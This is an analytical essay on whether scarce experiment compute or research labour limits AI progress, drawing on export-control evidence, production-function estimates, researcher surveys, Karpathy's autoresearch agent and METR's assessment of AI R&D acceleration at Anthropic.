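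Chinese developers say the compute shortage matters. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to research on its next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to meet delivery demands.

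OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, although the spending figures given earlier cover different periods.

DeepSeek responded partly by designing models around its hardware. DeepSeek-V3 stores many numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 and activates only a small part of the network for each token. The activated parts can be on different servers, so the team limited each token to at most four servers, which reduced traffic over the slow links between them. DeepSeek published these methods, and other developers have adopted several.

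Even so, DeepSeek's experiments used substantial compute. Barnett's list includes five that the company developed or tested itself, and each used more compute than training GPT-2. Together they took at least 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 370,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of 2.8 million H800-hours for DeepSeek-V3 covers the model's training but leaves out earlier research and ablations. The company shows what a good team can do with less compute than its rivals, but it still has far more than a university group.

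At the start of 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged behind the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A follower can save many experiments by copying what works, so laboratories with a small fraction of OpenAI's budget need not fall further behind each year, as they should if progress depended only on experiment compute. If only 2% of ideas succeed, a pioneer needs an average of 50 tests to find one that works, while a follower that reads the result may need only one or two to get the same idea working.

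Laboratories can learn what works from published papers. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on answers from a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from Claude. Training on such answers could narrow the gap in test scores without any new discovery about how to train models, which would make the gap a poor measure of how productive a laboratory's own experiments are.

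The controls did not fully determine how much compute the laboratories had, either. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the ban. Some firms rented chips in other countries, and smugglers brought banned chips into China. Chinese chips met some of the remaining demand. A laboratory that was good at research may also have been good at finding chips, so comparing laboratories within China would not isolate the effect of compute.

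What happened under the controls therefore supports the claim that a developer with much less R&D compute can stay fairly close to the leaders as long as it can learn from them. It doesn't show that scarcity helps research or that extra compute would have been wasted. Testing either idea would require estimating how far the same laboratories would have got with unrestricted access to chips. The efficiency methods might have appeared anyway, since they also save money for companies that can buy as many chips as they like.

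### Start-ups after the arrival of cloud computing

*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) provides a better-controlled comparison from a different industry. It examines how investors behave when early tests become cheap. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet, so a new web company no longer had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. The paper compares types of start-ups that benefited from cloud computing with types that benefited little, before and after Amazon's service opened.

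First investments in the types that benefited became smaller relative to those in the other types. Investors backed more companies with younger and less experienced founders, gave them less supervision, and abandoned more of them after the first round. The companies that got further funding rose more in value. The paper calls this approach "spray and pray".

A simple rule explains why cheaper tests can have this effect. An investor should pay for a test if:

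Chance of success × profit if it succeeds > cost of the test

Suppose a successful start-up would bring an investor a profit of $50 million. If the first test costs $5 million, the investor needs at least a 10% chance of success. If it costs $500,000, a 1% chance is enough. Cheaper tests therefore make unlikely ideas worth trying. When investors fund more of these ideas, a larger share of start-ups should fail, and those that succeed should be worth more relative to the first investment.

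The design is stronger than a simple comparison of rich and poor laboratories because it follows both types of start-ups over time. An event that affected all start-ups equally, such as the 2008 financial crisis, would not bias the comparison. But smartphones and app stores spread soon after cloud computing and may have helped many of the same companies, so cloud computing may not account for the whole difference.

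The study supports the claim that cheaper tests change which ideas get funding. It measures investments and company values, which may be poor measures of technical progress. For example, a food-delivery company can become valuable without advancing computer science. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also found a drawback. Funding shifted towards ideas that investors could test quickly and cheaply, and the share going to complex technologies fell. The total number of good ideas could rise while hard ones got less attention.

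The same could happen in AI research if small tests became much cheaper but large ones did not. Researchers might then spend more time on improvements that show up in a two-minute run and less on ideas that need a large model. Some speedrun contestants have worked for months to save a few seconds, but nobody knows what they would have done otherwise.

### Why no randomised test has settled it

A direct test would randomly assign different compute budgets to similar researchers and compare what they discover. This would separate the effect of compute from the effects of talent, data and salary, which none of the four kinds of evidence fully does.

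Such a trial would be expensive, mainly because of researchers' pay. Suppose the standard deviation of researchers' output equals its average. By the rule used earlier to plan repeated runs, detecting a 25% difference takes 16 × (1 ÷ 0.25)², or 256, researchers in each group. If each researcher gets 1,000 GPU-hours in one group and 10,000 in the other, the compute costs about $8.3 million at $2.95 per GPU-hour. Paying all 512 researchers for 2,000 hours of work at $150 an hour costs another $154 million.

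Even a trial of that size may be too small. If a few discoveries account for most of the value, as the research on fat tails suggests might happen, the standard deviation could be twice the average or more. At twice the average, each group would need 1,024 people.

The researchers would also have to agree on how to measure output. Counting papers would favor a group that published many small results, but counting only large discoveries might give zero for both groups after a year. Some ideas would need tests on large models, which could use more compute than the trial itself. If one group read the other's papers, the difference in their output would shrink, even though the larger budget had helped both. The companies best able to run such a trial would have to take chips from projects they consider important, and would have little reason to publish the results.

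A smaller trial could use something like the speedrun, where everyone agrees on the target and results arrive within minutes. If a larger compute budget doubled people's progress, and the standard deviation was again equal to the average, 16 people per group would be enough to detect the effect. Paying 32 people for four weeks would cost about $770,000. The organisers would learn whether more compute helps people find improvements to a small model, but they would need larger runs to find out whether those improvements hold at larger scale.

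## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can still hire more researchers or use AI systems to do some of the research work. How much this helps depends on the work they do. For the one-slot team described earlier, removing all the human work added only three tests in 90 days, so extra researchers would hardly help by getting that work done faster. They could help the team learn more from the same chips by picking better tests, making each test smaller or stopping failing runs sooner.

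Forecasters care about this question because AI systems could increase research labour much faster than chip makers can increase the supply of chips. Some expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods, and so themselves, faster and faster without extra hardware. If research needs compute as much as it needs labour, a shortage of compute could slow or prevent such an explosion.

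### The production function

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. For research, a common choice is:

Research output = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both set to 1 at today's level. The output is the speed of progress, also 1 today. The number a sets the weight of labour relative to compute, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

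σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and having a lot of one helps little without more of the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

Suppose a is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, and output approaches 0.5^−5, or 32. A laboratory with unlimited researchers would therefore progress at most 32 times as fast as today. Because a is 0.5, both inputs have equal weight, so the same limit would apply to a laboratory with unlimited compute and its current researchers.

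When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, L^a × K^(1−a), which has no ceiling. With a at 0.55, four times the labour gives 4^0.55, or 2.1, times the output, four times the compute gives 1.9 times, and four times both gives four times. With compute fixed, a laboratory would need about 545 times as much labour to progress 32 times as fast.

The next table shows the speed of progress when only labour grows and a is 0.5.

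| ρ | σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Doubling the staff gives almost the same result in every row, but the rows differ enormously at 1,000 times the labour. A manager who has seen a laboratory double in size would therefore have little idea which row is right.

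The result also depends on the weight a. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company splits its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's effect matches its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a is one third, quadrupling labour would multiply output by only 1.6 in the Cobb-Douglas case.

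### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory kept its costs as low as it could. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, such a laboratory uses more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more:

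Compute per researcher ∝ (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory uses 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute falls relative to its spending on wages. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute doubles relative to wages.

In the first version, K is the amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

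Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, tests comparable in scale to the laboratory's largest training runs:

Experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x measures how much a laboratory gains from small-scale tests. If it can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. Because the largest models grew quickly, a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. The laboratories did not respond by relying much more on labour, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the formula, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the laboratory could also run more near-frontier experiments.

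Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The contrast between their two estimates held in most of their checks. For DeepMind alone, which had the best wage data, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. With a at 0.5, a value of 0.89 would limit research to roughly 300 times today's speed. The estimate's standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could also be slightly above 1.

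The compute data are the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. They took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, one to three, from a single press report and applied it to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant and puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the second regression. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of their wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

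One reader of an earlier version calculated that the method implied only about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI, although the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error would bias the first estimate only if it changed along with wages and compute prices. Another reader doubted that the laboratories' spending reflected their preferences, because a fast-growing company may not be able to hire as quickly as it wants.

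Whitfill and Wu are also among the authors of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### Why compute may matter less than the formula suggests

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Sceptics at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.4, so unlimited labour would speed up progress only about sixfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed. He argues that AI research is less constrained than these estimates imply.

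One of his reasons is that the studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion could multiply labour by thousands. Studies of longer periods also tend to find higher values of ρ, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

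The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly points out that standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

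Better researchers could get more from the same compute by choosing better tests. If 2% of ideas work, a researcher who somehow picked only those would have 50 times as many successes with the same number of runs. Researchers could also use smaller tests. At the rates found in DataDecide, a laboratory could make 50 small comparisons of training data with the compute needed for one large one and get about 40 right, compared with 25 by guessing. These gains are limited because a researcher can at best pick only ideas that work, and ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

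Davidson's most important argument is that better methods reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. After three such improvements, they can run eight times as many. K would then grow along with L, even if the laboratory bought no more chips.

Sceptics can answer that this applies only to models of a fixed ability. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs use all the compute available, the number of useful experiments stays the same however efficient the methods become. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress had not slowed by 2025, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than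 ten years earlier because the largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of compute.

That history doesn't settle the matter, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for the loss. The growth of the largest runs may also have helped, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest improvements are worth much more at large scale. That help would end in a software intelligence explosion, because the hardware would stop growing.

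### What the years since AlexNet imply

A commenter on Davidson's article raised a different objection to the formula. In the 13 years since AlexNet, the commenter wrote, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million, while research labour had grown by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. If labour and compute were strong complements, one of them should have become almost worthless over that period.

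Suppose ρ is −0.4 and compute and labour mattered equally in 2012. If compute then grew 100-million-fold and labour a thousandfold, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that doubling compute would raise output by less than 1%. Yet laboratories spend billions of dollars on compute. If the two inputs instead matter equally today, extra researchers would have added almost nothing in 2012, which the commenter also found hard to believe.

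Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against the simple formula and raised his estimate of ρ in response. But he thought the argument was weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown by many orders of magnitude. If that number stayed constant while useful labour grew tenfold, and ρ were −0.4, compute would matter more than before, but doubling the staff would still raise output by about 20%. This is consistent with the present, when laboratories pay very high salaries and their researchers also ask for more chips.

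In his article, Davidson estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He argues that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The difference already seems substantial at 1,000 times the labour, which in the table speeds up progress 10 times at −0.2 and 32 times at 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will increase effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. He describes the article as a rough research note.

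### Companies with too little time

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagine three companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years.

| Company | H100s | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 500 million | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 10 million | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years |

SlowCorp also has fewer researchers than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has a huge automated workforce. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most readers would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its single week than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that those readers should then expect AutomatedCorp to achieve correspondingly more than NormalCorp, because it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped being useful at exactly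 the level companies have today. They put the speed-up from full automation at 10 times or more, with a best guess of about 20.

But SlowCorp has little time to run its chips, just as its people have little time to work. If each run took 72 hours, it could complete only two in sequence, and its 500 million chips couldn't make each run 50 times faster because there is a limit to how large a batch can usefully be. One commenter proposed a fairer comparison, in which the chips run for the whole period but the people work for only a small part of it, and expected this version of SlowCorp to achieve much more.

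AutomatedCorp has the opposite problem. Its researchers think 50 times as fast, so a 72-hour run would seem to them to take 150 days. They would have plenty of time to plan each test and could run many at once, but hardware speed would still limit any search in which each test depends on the previous result. The production function omits this limit because it includes the amount of compute but not the time each run takes.

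The symmetry between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp also depends on ρ. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a = 0.5, dividing labour by 50 makes progress seven times slower, and multiplying it by 50 makes progress seven times faster. With ρ at −0.4, the same changes make progress 14 times slower and only 3.5 times faster. Someone could therefore be sure that SlowCorp would do badly and still expect only a modest gain from automation. The asymmetry may arise because SlowCorp's staff could not write code fast enough to keep their chips busy and so would have little use for more, whereas researchers at real companies say they want more compute.

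### What AI researchers have estimated

Owen's *Automation of AI R&D*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, reports interviews with researchers, who considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected automation to focus on coding at first. Most predicted that AI systems able to solve existing tests of engineering skill would significantly speed up AI research.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, multiplying research labour by 900. The researchers thought compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck, but that the extra labour could get significantly more out of each experiment.

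Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined figure rose to 14. Neither figure is very reliable, because the same people gave such different answers depending on how the question was asked.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, converts these figures into speed-ups of 10 and 28 times for software alone. It assumes that software has accounted for half of recent AI progress. In the production function with a at 0.5, a tenfold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies that ρ is about −0.2, and a 28-fold speed-up implies a value just below 0. That is almost exactly Davidson's preferred range, but the match is weak confirmation because he drew on conversations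 with AI researchers to choose that range.

Davidson and Houlden also did their own calculation, which treats 30 times as many researchers differently from researchers who are 30 times as fast. People who work in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts, so the calculation gives extra researchers a smaller exponent:

Speed-up = 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

They settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They used a Cobb-Douglas formula, which assumes that scarce compute never caps progress.

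For *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, forecasters asked researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute, and the answer was about 40%. If that held at every scale, a researcher's speed would be proportional to the available compute raised to the power of 0.22. If 900 times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would work at 22% of today's speed, and together they would do nearly 200 times as much work if none of it overlapped. With further assumptions, the forecasters estimated a software speed-up of 21 times. Researchers can probably judge the effect of losing 90% of their compute, since it resembles moving from a company to a university. Losing 99.9% is harder to imagine and might make many experiments impossible.

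*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) presents a larger and newer set of interviews, conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It reports that many leading researchers expect AI to have a greater impact than any earlier technological revolution because AI systems will automate AI research, creating a feedback loop. The strength of that loop depends on how much the extra labour can achieve with the compute available.

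### The argument in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach, because they doubt that anyone yet knows the right production function. People and AI systems have different strengths, and nobody understands well how much greater intelligence helps research. They ask instead how much research speeds up when AI models improve by a small amount. If each improvement speeds up research enough to make the next one come sooner, progress keeps accelerating without more compute or people. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

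Return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The product therefore exceeds 1 if a one-point rise in the index increases research productivity by at least 15%.

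One estimate of how close companies are to the threshold of 15% per point compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Reaching it would have required a more than ninefold gain.

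The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the staff's estimate very likely too high, and if compute stays fixed, a fourfold gain in what people get done raises research output less than fourfold. In the Cobb-Douglas example with a at 0.55, four times the labour gave 2.1 times the output, or about 5% per point. But the benefit of each point seems to be growing, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

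Some evidence suggests that AI systems are getting better at the judgements that save compute. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But AI labour also uses compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI agents did all the labour and shared chips with the experiments, then under the Cobb-Douglas formula with a at 0.55, 55% of the chips would go to the agents and 45% to experiments. Doubling the agents' efficiency would then raise output by 46%.

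Tadepalli gives a more detailed model of the compute that runs AI researchers, but explicitly leaves out the compute they need for experiments. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems can do a growing share of research tasks and need less and less compute for each one. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew on the range of published estimates, though Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depended mostly on how quickly AI systems become more efficient, and little on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

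Forecasters had been more cautious a year earlier. In a pilot study by METR (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

Better evidence on substitution would have to come from the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute or, more simply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The managers' answers would help estimate a, but they could not settle the dispute over ρ, because doubling labour makes progress 1.38 to 1.41 times as fast for any ρ between −0.4 and 0. Even ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast. To separate these values of ρ clearly, a trial would have to increase labour at least a hundredfold, and no company could hire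 that many researchers. A company might be able to use AI agents instead, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, if the agents can do researchers' work.

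## AI agents that run experiments

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Given a goal, an agent can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the result and choose what to try next. A person then only has to set the goal and check the results.

By Amdahl's law, the gain from removing human work depends on how long the runs are. Removing it gave the one-slot team only three more tests in 90 days when runs took 72 hours, but would raise the total from 267 to 25,920 if runs took five minutes. Agents also remove the limit on how many slots one person can keep full, so a team can use as many chips as it can pay for.

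Most of those 25,920 tests would be small variations, because few teams have that many good ideas. At the rates assumed earlier (2% real improvements and 5% false alarms), the team would have to separate about 520 real improvements from 1,270 false ones. An agent could repeat all of these tests with new seeds using about 150 GPU-hours in total. Someone would still have to judge which confirmed gains are likely to hold in a larger model and are worth a compute-intensive test.

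### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described an open system called autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. skills.sh's *Autoresearch* sets out the loop:

1. A person writes the agent's instructions in a text file.
2. The agent edits the training program. It may change the model, the optimiser or the hyperparameters.
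3. The program trains the model for five minutes on a GPU, then measures its loss in bits per byte on text held back from training.
4. If the loss is lower than before, the agent keeps the change. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. The agent returns to step 2.

The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. It cannot change how the system measures the loss, so it cannot improve its score by making the test easier.

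*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, by anwarshamim01, reports that 126 experiments run by an AI agent on a single H100 lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 (2.8%). At five minutes each, the runs would use 10.5 GPU-hours and cost about $31 at $2.95 per GPU-hour, plus the cost of running the agent.

Karpathy also let an agent work for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. That is a success rate of just under 3%. 700 five-minute experiments would take 58 hours if run one after another, so the agent must have used shorter runs or done more than one at a time.

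Under the keep-or-discard rule, the agent tests each new change on top of those it has already kept. This partly addresses Shazeer's complaint that promising changes often fail to work together, because the agent drops a change that raises the loss by clashing with an earlier one. But it also drops any change that would help only in combination with another it hasn't tried yet.

A single lower score is enough for the agent to keep a change, so some of the 20 may be luck. Suppose that none of the 700 changes had any effect and the scores varied at random. The second score would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Adding these up gives:

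1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

The agent would therefore keep about six useless changes. Rerunning each successful experiment with a few new seeds would catch most of them and take only a few extra hours at this model size.

The five-minute limit also favours some ideas over others. It fixes the training time, not the amount of text, so a change that speeds up each step on that particular GPU can win even if the model learns less from each token. A method that starts slowly would lose even if it would overtake the others after an hour.

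### Whether the gains held on a larger model

The experiments had used a model with 12 layers. Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a model with 24 layers, and they cut its training time by 11%. According to anwarshamim01, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, and a later entry on the same leaderboard took 1.65 hours.

So the changes helped a model with twice as many layers. It is harder to tell how much of the original gain carried over, because the overnight result is a reduction in loss and the larger model's result is a reduction in time. The test also covered all 20 changes together, so a few strong ones could have made up for others that had no effect or were harmful.

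A two-hour run is still tiny, and the gains from the NanoGPT speedrun and from new optimisers seemed to shrink as models grew. A lab would have to test autoresearch's changes at several larger sizes, and those tests take far longer than five minutes whether a person or an agent starts them.

The agent's output does compare well with human work in the time it took. METR estimated that speedrun contestants needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. At that rate, an 11% gain would take weeks. However, dozens of people had already found the easy improvements to the speedrun, while Karpathy's code had probably received less attention.

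### What the laboratories count as automated

Karpathy's agent had a single number to improve, which most research at a large laboratory lacks. The laboratories report their own figures for how much of that research their models now do.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

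Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* points out that this figure includes the 26%. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

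Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The much larger share at AL3 could speed research up more, but people have to spend time directing that work closely.

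Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

OpenAI uses a different measure, the length of the tasks its models can do. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction, with people setting the priorities, and completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI aims to have a model by March 2028 that can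 advance deep learning research.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on less neatly defined questions. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may judge work on their own question harshly. Still, an agent that can build and run an experiment may not be able to identify which experiment would answer the question.

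Newer models save people a lot of time on a task with a clear target. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a staff survey, but the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps over working without AI.

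### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether models are improving faster as a result. METR studied that question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

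The team had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, records of how efficient the company's methods had become, headcounts, and spending on agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a range of topics agreed in advance, which left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

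METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. In the second case, part of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error.

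METR's figure of 1.9 times also depends on unreleased models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. It is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had given in its own report on Haiku 5.5 because it includes those models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. They add that progress on messier work may have sped up less.

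METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it describes this figure as very uncertain. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Staff estimated much larger benefits to themselves. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Interviewees also told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people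 rather than from agents working alone.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. That seems to count against the most pessimistic estimates of how well labour can replace compute, but Anthropic can also buy more chips in that time. The finding would be more informative if the company's compute had stayed fixed while its agents improved. METR says its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the result.

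### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80%.

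Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

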